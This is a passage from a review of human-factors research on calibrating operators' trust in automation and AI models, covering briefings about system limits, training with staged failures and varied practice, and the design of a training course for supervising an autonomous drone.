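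Designers can put information about a system's limits on the screen. de Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, proposed "trust cues", displays meant to match operators' trust to how trustworthy the system is. A briefing is simpler, and Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested one in a simulation of air traffic control. Controllers looked for aircraft that would come too close together, with help from a tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group learned beforehand that the tool would be less reliable in those scenarios.

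The briefed controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as Masalonis had predicted, but their overall performance was no better. They were more likely to report conflicts, including ones that did not exist. In signal detection terms, the briefing shifted their response bias without making them better at telling conflicts from safe traffic.

Whether such a shift is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a controller has a *d′* of 2 and moves the bias *c* from 0.5 to 0. The hit rate rises from 69% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 7% to 16%, by the formulas used earlier for baggage screeners. If 10 of every 1,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, the controller catches 1.5 more conflicts and raises 91 more false alarms, or about 60 for each extra conflict caught. That may be worthwhile when a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people, but not if the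 false alarms take up time the controller needs for real conflicts.

The briefed controllers also said they were more willing to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was generally appropriate. This willingness depended on how much they trusted the tool only among the unbriefed controllers. Perhaps controllers who knew where the tool was weak felt free to rely on it elsewhere, while the others had only their general trust to guide them. This would fit the situation-specific model, but the evidence is the controllers' own reports of how they used the tool.

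### Warnings in place of a first bad experience

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) examines what drivers gain from an accurate description of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times in six weeks, all with identical cruise control. Beforehand, a third of them read a correct description, a third read one that omitted problems they would meet, and a third read one that added problems they would not meet. They also did a visual side task while driving, and the researchers took doing less of it in a situation as a sign that the driver expected trouble there. A doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, includes the experiment and reports the results.

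| Description of the cruise control | Trust over the three drives | Response to possible trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Did less of the side task when real problems were likely |
| Omitted real problems | Fell steadily | Did so only after first meeting each problem |
| Added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Became less wary of those problems by the second drive |

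The correct description therefore changed behaviour as well as trust. Drivers with the incomplete description caught up after meeting a problem once, so the correct description spared drivers one unprepared encounter. This matters much more when the driver is approaching a stopped car at 75 mph than when the encounter is harmless.

By the end, the three groups understood the system in much more similar ways, but trust in the system kept falling among those who had read the incomplete description. Everyone had used the same cruise control, so its performance alone cannot explain the difference in trust. Being surprised by its failures seems to have lowered trust further.

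A German simulator experiment published in 2019 also suggests that people lose less trust after a malfunction if they have been warned about it. Researchers asked 47 people to rate their trust in a highly automated car, from 1 to 7, at intervals during a drive. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through. Some of these people had learned beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors, and had experienced a malfunction in a practice run. Their average trust hardly changed after the malfunction, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among those who experienced the malfunction without this preparation, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 but recovered to 5.55 at the next rating.

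The result is tentative because these two groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers did not directly test the difference between them. The preparation also combined an explanation with practice. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, everyone had experienced an unexplained malfunction in practice, and trust still fell from 5.69 to 5.06 when the car malfunctioned during the main drive, which suggests that the explanation mattered. But the researchers did not test whether prepared drivers watched the road more carefully, and steady trust is not evidence that they did.

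Drivers' understanding of a system may matter more than their trust in it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' understanding of the cruise control affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

### Limits that operators never meet

Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred soon stopped expecting them. They were right to do so in that experiment, because the warnings were false. But a true warning about a rare problem feels the same as a false one to a driver who has not yet encountered the problem.

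Suppose a car fails to detect 5% of stationary vehicles, as stated in its manual. The chance of ten encounters without a failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so ten uneventful encounters are very weak evidence against the stated rate. A driver who initially believes the manual and learns by the delta rule at a rate of 0.1 would still lower their estimate of the failure rate from 5% to 1.7% after those ten encounters.

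Drivers can also forget accurate warnings about a system's limits. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied drivers using adaptive cruise control on real roads. According to the thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, which also covers this study, 15 people new to the system read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust and learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours of driving. They tended to forget limits they had read about but not encountered. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of these limits periodically, perhaps on the car's own display.

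A stated accuracy figure may lose its influence in a similar way. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, cite a 2019 study in which an AI model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but much less once they had seen the model at work. People may be wrong to discount the figure if it comes from thousands of cases and they have seen only twenty, but discounting it makes more sense if their cases are harder than those in the original test.

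### A list of limits or a reminder of responsibility

Driver assistance systems have so many limits that few drivers could remember them all. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, tested whether a simpler message would work as well as a long list of limits. They made two eight-minute videos about adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. One listed 41 situations in which one of the systems might not work. The other stressed the driver's responsibility and showed only two such situations, each with one ending in which a driver looking at a phone crashed and another in which a driver watching the road did not.

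Sixty-one people watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it and four to nine weeks later. For each clip, they described what they would do if they were using the two systems. In half of the clips, the correct response was to take over.

Both videos lowered people's trust in the systems in clips of situations where the systems would have trouble. People who had never used the systems also judged better when to take over after watching either video, and this improvement lasted until the final session. People who already used the systems did not improve significantly. The video listing the systems' limits also made people more ready to take over whether or not they needed to, a shift in bias like that of the air traffic controllers. By the final session, the two videos no longer differed significantly in this effect.

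DeGuzman (2023) describes the experiment in more detail in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Every group watched a video, and everyone saw the same 16 clips each time, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition. The evidence for a lasting effect is also weaker than it looks, because only two of the 25 people who used the systems between sessions had been new to them at the start. Nearly all the novices therefore had no uneventful drives with the systems that could have made them forget the warnings.

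DeGuzman and Donmez also report that people who saw the list of limits trusted the systems less in clips where the systems would have worked. But that comparison combines ratings from before and after the videos, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Learning about limits did not make everyone more cautious. After the videos, 31% of participants said they would do fewer distracting things while using the systems, but 15% said they would do more. Two people who had seen the list said they would feel more comfortable with distractions in situations where they now expected the systems to work. The situation-specific model would predict this response, which is dangerous if the list is incomplete, as Ford's manual was.

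The two approaches also had different effects on behaviour in a driving simulator. DeGuzman and others divided 47 drivers into groups that received responsibility training, limitation training or no training. All drove with a system that monitored their attention, and all met eight situations in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision. In four of these, the cruise control could not brake hard enough. When there were no signs of upcoming trouble, drivers with responsibility training took fewer glances of three seconds or longer at a side task than the other two groups. Drivers with limitation training took over more slowly than both other groups.

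Responsibility training therefore seems to have kept drivers' eyes on the road, but there is no sign that it made them take over faster than untrained drivers. Learning about limits may have slowed people down because they hesitated while comparing the scene with what they had learned, or because they treated anything the training had not mentioned as safe. With about 16 people in each group and many measures, the slowdown could also be due to chance. The experiment took about three hours, so it does not show how long the better habits lasted.

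Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) also found evidence that knowledge fails to improve decisions. In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, they ran two experiments with 60 people each. Every kind of training they tried generally improved knowledge of driver assistance systems. Training with feedback produced the largest gains, and training in a real car worked better than video. In a simulator afterwards, however, no kind of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the systems off. The experiments had no untrained group and no simulator drive before training, so they could compare kinds of training only with each other and cannot show whether training itself improves these decisions.

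A warning about a specific limit is most useful when operators can see the condition coming and do something about it. A driver who knows that lane keeping fails in heavy rain can switch it off when the rain starts. The Mach-E's limit with stopped cars is harder to act on, because a driver who knew about it would have to stay below 65 mph or watch the road constantly. Drivers should watch the road anyway, as responsibility training tells them, but knowing the specific limit might give them a better reason to do it.

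### Teaching people where an AI model is weak

Engineers can list many of a car's limits because they designed them, but often nobody knows in advance where an AI model is weak. Researchers have to find those weaknesses before they can teach people about them. In a 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues selected examples from a question-answering task that showed where a model did well or badly. People answered each one, learned whether they and the model had been right, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the model. About half of them correctly worked out where the model went wrong, and those people performed better afterwards.

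In a later version of the method, software writes the lessons instead. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, describe it as a way to introduce people to an AI model before they start using it. It works as follows:

1. People do the task alone and then with the model's advice. The researchers record which answers are right and when people choose to use the model's answer.
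2. Software converts each example, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar numbers.
3. An algorithm searches for groups of similar examples on which people would make fewer mistakes if they always used the model's answer, or always ignored it.
4. A language model describes each group in words. The software looks for examples outside the group that fit the description, and examples inside it that don't, and the language model uses these to improve the description.
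5. Each lesson starts with one example from a group. The learner answers it, finds out whether they and the model were right, and then sees the group's description, advice on whether to use the model there, and more examples. Learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In the third step, the algorithm looks for groups of cases where people lose correct answers by using the model too much or too little. Suppose people alone are right on 60 of 100 similar photographs, the model is right on 85, and people use the model's answer on a random 20. They will get about 65 right (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 85). Always using the model would get 85 right, so a lesson could add 20 correct answers. If the model is terrible on another group but people already ignore it there, a lesson would add none, so the algorithm leaves that group out.

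Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with about 50 people in each training condition. In the other, people answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
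| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and on-screen recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on traffic lights but did not help with the academic questions. The researchers suggest that the lessons did not help there because the AI was far better than people at those questions and its written explanations sometimes made its uncertainty clear. The on-screen recommendations about whether to use the AI's answer in each case did not significantly improve performance on either task. In the traffic-light task, people who had both the lessons and the recommendations used the AI's answer 67% of the time, compared with 26% after lessons alone, but were no more accurate.

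Everyone in these experiments, including those who had no lessons, read a card with facts about the model. For the traffic-light task, the card listed the model's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. These figures were hard to use because someone who doesn't yet know whether an image contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. A description such as "a highway at night with little traffic" avoids this problem. People who had only the card did no better with the AI than people working alone.

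The experiment does not show that the new algorithm or its descriptions caused the improvement. Another group scored 80.4% after practising with feedback on examples that a different algorithm had found, without descriptions. The difference between that and 82.6% could be due to chance. People also used the AI more after the lessons, so they may have scored higher by accepting more correct advice without catching more of the AI's errors, as students did in the uncrewed-vehicle task. They took the test soon after the lessons, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

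### Feedback about an operator's own trust

Operators can also receive information about themselves, such as a message that they trust a system too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about missions for uncrewed vehicles. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. A more transparent display made decisions more accurate, but the messages did not, even when combined with that display.

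A message like this tells people that their trust is misplaced without identifying which advice is wrong. In the vehicle experiment described earlier, students who could not see the aid's calculations were right about 82.5% of the time. If scepticism had led them to reject a random tenth of the advice they would otherwise have accepted, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%, because most of that advice was correct. The messages in the 2025 experiment instead asked people to check more carefully. That can help only people who were not already checking carefully and who can recognise an error.

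## Does practising with failures help?

A trainer can also make a system fail during practice, so that operators experience a failure where it does no harm. In experiments, people trained this way checked the system more and missed fewer later failures than people who had only been warned. The benefit seems mostly limited to the kind of failure they practised, and there is little evidence about how long it lasts.

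### Wrong diagnoses on a simulated spacecraft

Much of the evidence comes from a Berlin laboratory that uses a simulation called AutoCAMS. Participants supervise a spacecraft's life-support system, which controls oxygen, pressure and temperature by itself until a part such as a valve breaks. An automated aid then raises the alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Participants first learn to diagnose faults by hand so that they can check the aid. They also have two small side tasks, one of which is recording a reading every minute.

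Each reading is hidden until the participant clicks on its tank, flow meter or graph, and disappears again after ten seconds, so the researchers know which readings each person opened. For each fault, they work out which readings would confirm or refute the aid's diagnosis, then calculate what share of these the participant opened before ordering the repair. Someone who opens three out of four scores 0.75. This partly answers Moray's complaint that researchers infer complacency from missed failures alone. However, a full score requires opening every relevant reading, which may be more than an ideal operator would do if checks took time from important work.

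Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this kind of task with 24 people to test whether seeing a few wrong diagnoses in training would make them less complacent. Those who had seen the aid fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. Those who did had generally checked less beforehand.

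The 21% error rate represents only about five people, too few to show that the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking. Even if the two groups were the same size and four of the five people who made errors had not encountered failures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Manzey and colleagues tested the effect on errors with 88 engineering students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, that they told all the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

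| | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Because every student had received the warning, the difference between 20% and 5% measures fairly directly how much experiencing a failure adds to hearing about one. But the failure came at the start of the test session, not in separate training.

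In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. They kept checking at that rate throughout, without taking significantly longer to respond to the aid. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

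The errors provide less support for a lasting effect. Nearly all the benefit came from the students tested after five correct diagnoses. Among those tested after 20, the two groups differed by one person. The protection may have faded within two hours, or the students with no earlier failure may have been lucky. With 22 people in each group, the sample is too small to tell which.

More checking would not have prevented every error either. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, so a trainer who only counted checks would have found nothing wrong, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.

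### Failures of a different kind

An aid can also fail by missing a fault. In a separate 2008 experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey examined whether practice with such misses helps, and whether it also protects people from wrong diagnoses. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid might fail. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the others. The students in the first group knew about the misses because they recorded every fault and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute session how they had done.

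The test followed the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed instructions.

| | Only warned | Met misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
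| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |

The difference at the first missed fault is large, even though the percentages represent only about 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. It had almost disappeared by the second, about 20 minutes later, because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first. Their improvement is also some of the clearest evidence for a first-failure effect. They might have improved because the second missed fault was easier to notice, but the students who had trained with misses did equally well on both.

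The training therefore spared these students from facing one failure unprepared, much as a correct description of cruise control did for drivers in Beggiato and Krems's experiment. Its value depends on how much harm the first real failure would do. If an operator's first missed alarm would interrupt production for only a few minutes, it may be cheaper to let the operator learn on the job, but on a spacecraft the first missed alarm could be fatal.

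It is less clear how the training worked. Students whose training included misses opened more readings, which suggests they were watching more closely. But students who noticed the first fault the system missed did not open significantly more readings than those who didn't. Those who noticed it may have paid more attention to the readings they opened, or the groups may have been too small to show a difference.

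Practice with misses did not help students reject wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, 74 per cent of them followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with little difference between the groups. By then, everyone had worked through two faults that the aid missed, so this result alone is not a fair measure of the training. The figures for checking diagnoses are better evidence because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test, and they also show no benefit.

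Practice with wrong diagnoses likewise does not seem to prepare people for faults the aid misses. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 report in which people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

A larger experiment, published in 2016, tested people a week after training. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar task, with automation that either was always right, missed some faults or misdiagnosed some. In the three-hour test, they all met both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to worry when the system reported nothing, and so felt reassured once it had detected the fault. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to far more errors than misses did, so training that covered only misses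 would leave out the more dangerous failure in this task.

Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in these narrow effects. The students judged the aid's alarm and its diagnoses separately, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend. Someone who has seen an alarm fail twice and every diagnosis prove correct has good reason to doubt only the alarm. But the training gave the students a misleading sample of the aid's performance. Every function that can fail in use has to fail at some point during training, or operators will reasonably conclude that it is reliable.

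Operators cannot practise with failures that nobody has foreseen, but they may handle them better if they understand how the system works. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) describe a 1988 experiment by Patrick and Haines in which some people learned rules of thumb for diagnosing faults and others heard a "technical story" about what each component did. The two groups did equally well on familiar faults, but those who had heard the story did better on new ones. These were faults in the equipment, however, and knowing how a valve works may not help an operator predict when the software that monitors it will be wrong.

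Training can reduce automation bias, but no training has eliminated it. A single failure cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, but some people in every one of the Berlin experiments still followed wrong advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is too pessimistic if it means that training makes no difference.

### Practice for drivers

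Drivers could use a simulator to practise with failures that are too dangerous to stage on a road, such as cruise control at 75 mph failing to slow for a stopped car. Supporters point out that pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and suggest that drivers should also experience icy roads and near-collisions there. The proposal is sensible, but there is little evidence yet that such training makes drivers better at supervising a car.

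The driving experiments described earlier don't show whether drivers who have practised with failures take over sooner or more safely than drivers who have only heard about them, but they offer some hints. In Beggiato and Krems's simulator, one harmless encounter with a problem made drivers more careful the next time. In Kraus and colleagues' German experiments (*The More You Know*, 2019), a practice malfunction seemed to protect drivers' trust only when it came with an explanation. Zhang, Kim and Brennan's training in a real car improved drivers' knowledge more than their decisions.

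If drivers learn as narrowly as the Berlin students did, practising with stopped cars would do little to make them check the lane keeping. A car has more functions than the spacecraft's aid, and each can fail in several ways, so a short session could cover only a few of the possible failures.

### Unpredictable scenarios for pilots

Pilots practise failures more than most operators, but the failures are often predictable. Regulators require standardised scenarios in pilots' regular checks, so airlines tend to use those same scenarios in training. Earlier research, including a simulator test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, suggested that skills learned this way may not transfer to unexpected emergencies.

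An emergency can also look different from the practised version. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down. Pilots had a checklist for runaway trim, a fault with similar effects. But the sensor failure had also set off alarms and false readings, so the crews were already trying to diagnose several problems at once.

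A Dutch experiment published in 2018 tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them did not normally fly. They all practised 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. An engine failure leaves more thrust on one side, so the aircraft turns and rolls, and the pilot has to counter this with the controls.

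Ten of the pilots knew what would fail before each run and practised each type of failure several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the wind and the side and timing of the engine failure. These pilots learned what the problem was and how to respond only after trying to deal with it once.

The pilots took the main test after the practice, in the same simulator session. On take-off from a different airport, the right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust. Later in the flight, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems separately, but never together or all the way to a landing. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust, so a pilot who slowed as usual before landing risked losing control. Pilots could avoid this by landing faster, or by approaching more steeply with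 little power.

The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during training, but they understood the test better and performed better on it. A trainer who judged the two methods by pilots' performance in practice would have chosen the less effective one.

The researchers also tested the pilots with a surprise unrelated to uneven thrust, in which the airspeed indicator read lower and lower after take-off. The groups did not differ significantly on this test. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots to apply a principle in new circumstances, but not to cope better with surprises in general. But with ten pilots in each group, the experiment had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

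It is also unclear which part of the training helped, because the researchers changed the order, the conditions and the advance information together. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* seems to describe the same experiment, although it reports 21 pilots. It gives the flight time in training as half an hour. It is encouraging that so little practice made a difference, but the pilots were tested before they had time to forget it.

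These pilots were flying a damaged aircraft by hand, not deciding whether to believe an automated system. Varied practice might also help operators who have to make that decision. An operator who always sees an aid make the same mistake may learn to recognise only that mistake. Seeing it misdiagnose several kinds of fault, at unpredictable times, may teach the operator to check it in general. The Berlin experiments did not test this, because each training group met only one type of failure.

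### Practising how to divide attention

Complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention between tasks, so another approach is to have them practise dividing it. In variable-priority training, people do several tasks at once while the instructor changes which one matters most. In a flight simulation, they might concentrate on keeping a target centred for ten minutes, then on managing fuel, then on watching the engine gauges.

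Such training may help people handle several tasks at once, but there is only weak evidence that it reduces how many automation failures they miss. It teaches operators that they can shift their attention, but it does not give them a reason to shift it to a task that the automation seems to be doing well. A staged failure gives them that reason. Instructors could combine the two methods, for example by telling operators to concentrate on something else and then making the automation fail.

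### How long the benefit lasts

A staged failure would be much more useful than a warning if people remembered it for longer. Over two months, drivers in Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues' study tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. Students who saw the Berlin aid fail once were still checking carefully two hours later. Because these periods are so different, the two results don't show that people remember a staged failure for longer.

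The longest gap between practice and test in these experiments was a week, and the experiment with that gap mainly showed how poorly people coped with a failure they had not practised. DeGuzman and Donmez's informational training videos still helped new users four to nine weeks later, though only in judging dashcam clips. The two results are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that the effects of practice last longer than those of a good briefing.

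To compare them properly, researchers would need to give two groups the same briefing, add staged failures for only one group, let both use a reliable system for several months, and then make it fail. Recent work on pilots is at an earlier stage. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026) investigated which events pilots find most unexpected, how they manage them and what they would change about training. The answers could help trainers choose which failures to stage, but they cannot show whether this kind of practice works.

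### Learning to distrust a good system

Failures have to be much more common in training than in use, or trainees might never see one. Trainees may therefore conclude that the system is worse than it is. In the experiment on missed faults, the aid missed two of ten in training. Suppose the real system missed only one in 1,000. An operator who weighted all cases equally, including those in training, would need to see another 190 without a miss before the estimated failure rate fell to 1% (2/200). An operator who learned by the delta rule at a rate of 0.1, moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, would need 29.

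In the experiments, distrust faded fairly quickly. Trust in the Berlin aid recovered from one failure after about 20 correct diagnoses. In the 2016 experiment, people who had trained with different kinds of automation began the test with different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared as they worked.

But participants in both experiments had to keep working with the system, so they saw it succeed. An operator who can switch it off may never see the successes that would restore trust. If the system gets 99% of cases right and the operator working alone gets 90%, switching it off for 200 cases leads to about 18 more mistakes. That would be reasonable if it prevented a fatal accident, but not if it prevented only one ordinary mistake.

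Distrust can also spread to parts of a system that work well. Bahner and colleagues contrast their results with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust spread from one function to another. If that happened in a car, a driver who had practised with cruise control failures might also stop using lane keeping that worked well.

Lower trust does less harm if operators respond by checking the system more instead of switching it off. The Berlin students who had seen a failure could open a few extra readings in seconds and still benefit from the aid when it was right. A driver has no similar way to check in advance whether the car will brake for a stopped vehicle, and can only keep watching the road.

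## How should a training programme be built?

The experiments on briefings, staged failures and varied practice each support part of a training programme, but none tested a whole programme. Anyone designing one for a complex job has to rely on reasoning for whatever the experiments didn't test.

| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Interview experts and search incident records for warning cues | Trainers do this, but experiments have not shown how much it adds |
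| Measure how often the system succeeds in each condition | Reasoning only |
| Build scenarios that approach, touch and cross each limit, and mix them with ordinary ones | Experiments support staged failures and varied practice, but have not tested this mixture |
| Ask trainees for a probability of success before each outcome | An experiment supports predicting what the system will do; asking for a probability is reasoning |
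| Give feedback immediately | Experiments support this as part of larger packages |
| Test on unseen scenarios | Reasoning, plus evidence that performance in practice can mislead trainers |
| Retest after a delay and after each software update | Reasoning, plus evidence that people forget limits and that updates move them |

### Finding the cues

Experts often cannot list the signs they rely on, so interviewers ask them to recall particular incidents and say what they noticed first, what they expected to happen next and what a newcomer would have missed. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes 41 such interviews, with 19 police officers and 22 military personnel. The researchers wanted to learn how people who are good at winning civilians' cooperation read a situation, so that others could be taught to do the same.

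A cue that experts mention may still be a poor predictor of failure. Suppose a company's drones fly themselves along power lines and photograph the equipment. Of the 6,000 logged missions on which nobody took over, 21 failed. The company's experienced operators worry about gusts, and the incident reports seem to support them, because 16 of the 21 failed missions were gusty. But 600 successful missions were gusty too, so the drones failed on only 16 of 616 gusty missions, or 2.6%.

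One operator then recalls that a drone in trouble makes repeated small steering corrections. The company checks its logs for gusts and corrections together.

| Conditions | Missions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts and repeated corrections | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Gusts only | 586 | 1 | 0.2% |
| No gusts | 5,384 | 5 | 0.1% |

Gusts are therefore a reason to watch the drone closely, and repeated corrections during gusts may be a reason to take over. The incident reports alone could not have shown this, because they leave out successful missions.

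### Measuring performance in each condition

The 50% failure rate comes from only 30 missions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Engineers would need about 100 flights in those conditions to estimate it to within ten percentage points. They could fly most of these in a simulator, as long as they checked some results against real flights.

The company also needs to know how well its operators fly by hand, because taking over helps only if they do better than the drone. Suppose they complete 99% of ordinary missions by hand and 80% of those with both gusts and repeated corrections. The drone completes about 99.9% of the ordinary missions and 50% of the others. An operator should then leave the drone alone on ordinary missions, including gusty ones, and take over when the repeated corrections begin.

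No single operator could work this out from experience. An operator who supervises four missions a day, 250 days a year, needs six years to see 6,000 missions, and only about 30 of those come near the system's limit. A company with 20 such operators logs 6,000 missions in less than four months.

### Building the scenarios

A simulator can present those 30 cases within days. According to Klein and Borders, Hoffman and colleagues recommended this in their 2014 work on accelerated expertise, calling it "tough case time compression". The trainer collects difficult cases that would normally be spread over years and presents them close together. Hoffman and colleagues wanted people to learn faster, reach a higher standard, adapt more easily to new work and remember more of what they had learned. Compressing the cases saves time, but it could cause people to remember less, because they usually remember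 more when they spread their practice out.

A course for the drone operators might contain 120 ten-minute scenarios, or 20 hours of practice:

- 60 ordinary missions without gusts.
- 30 missions that approach the limit. Gusts build up, but the drone holds steady.
- 15 missions that touch the limit. The drone makes repeated corrections and recovers.
- 15 missions that cross it. The corrections get larger until the drone drifts towards the cables.

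Trainees who saw only failures might learn to take over at the first gust. In service, they would take over on the 586 missions in every 6,000 that are gusty, even though the drone would almost always have completed them. The scenarios that approach the limit and end well should teach trainees to wait for the corrections.

The cables, weather and timing should vary, as in the Dutch experiment with airline pilots. If the drone has other limits, such as poor satellite reception near steel towers, each needs its own set of cases, because the Berlin students who practised with one kind of failure were no better prepared for another. The simulator also has to show steering corrections as they appear on the operator's real screen, or trainees will learn to look for the wrong thing.

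The drone fails in 12.5% of these scenarios but in only 0.35% of real missions. Trainers should tell trainees about this difference and give them the real rates, so that they do not leave the course believing the drone is unreliable.

### Predicting what the system will do

In *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) tested a course in which people predict a system's behaviour and immediately find out whether they were right. The course builds on the cognitive tutorials for AI that Mueller and colleagues described in 2021, which teach people about an AI system's strengths, weaknesses and limits.

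Linja began with 273 statements from social media posts by Tesla drivers, written in the first six weeks after the company widely released a test version of FSD in October 2021. Linja used the problems they described to write four rules. One was that the car often drives down the middle of a residential road without lane markings. A card for each rule gave a possible reason (here, that the car may treat the kerbs as the edges of its lane) and examples of when the rule did and did not apply.

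Forty-seven students each studied two of the four rules. They watched short clips that froze at a critical moment, predicted what the car would do next and received feedback. They then took a test of 12 clips without feedback, three for each rule. Their scores were 30% higher on the rules they had studied than on the others.

The experiment compared this course with no training, so it cannot show whether the cards work better than a simple list of limits. The students trained and took the test in the same 45-minute session, and they predicted what the car would do without having to decide when to take over. Their average trust in automation fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.70 after the test. Linja attributes this partly to seeing the car's failures, but the experiment cannot confirm that without a group that had no training at all.

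Linja could not measure how often each problem occurred, so the cards showed a green, yellow or red traffic light that combined how common and how dangerous the problem seemed. In earlier experiments with software that reads handwritten digits, Linja could give actual figures, such as the software misreading 78 of 100 zeros as sixes when the writer had left a gap in the circle. The drone company could add similar figures from its flight logs to its cards. It should also include examples of failures, because in the first digit experiment these helped people more than examples of successes.

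In the drone course, the simulator would pause before the outcome of each mission so that the trainee could estimate the probability that the drone will succeed. It would then show the outcome and the measured success rate for those conditions. Trainees need to see the rate because a single outcome can mislead. When gusts and repeated corrections occur together, the drone succeeds only half the time, so a trainee who is 90% sure of success is overconfident but will still seem right in half of those missions.

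If a trainee takes over from the drone, the simulator can replay the mission without the takeover so that the trainee learns whether the drone would have failed.

### Comparing choices with an expert panel

Some of an operator's decisions, such as where to look first or whether to land rather than fly further from the cables, have no measured success rate. Trainees can compare their choices on these decisions with experts' choices. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a way to do this for unusual emergencies such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein and others adapted it for the US military under the name ShadowBox.

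Trainees work through a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options (actions to take, cues to watch or information to seek) and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and record what the experts noticed that they had missed. The experts work through the scenarios in advance, so they do not have to attend the course.

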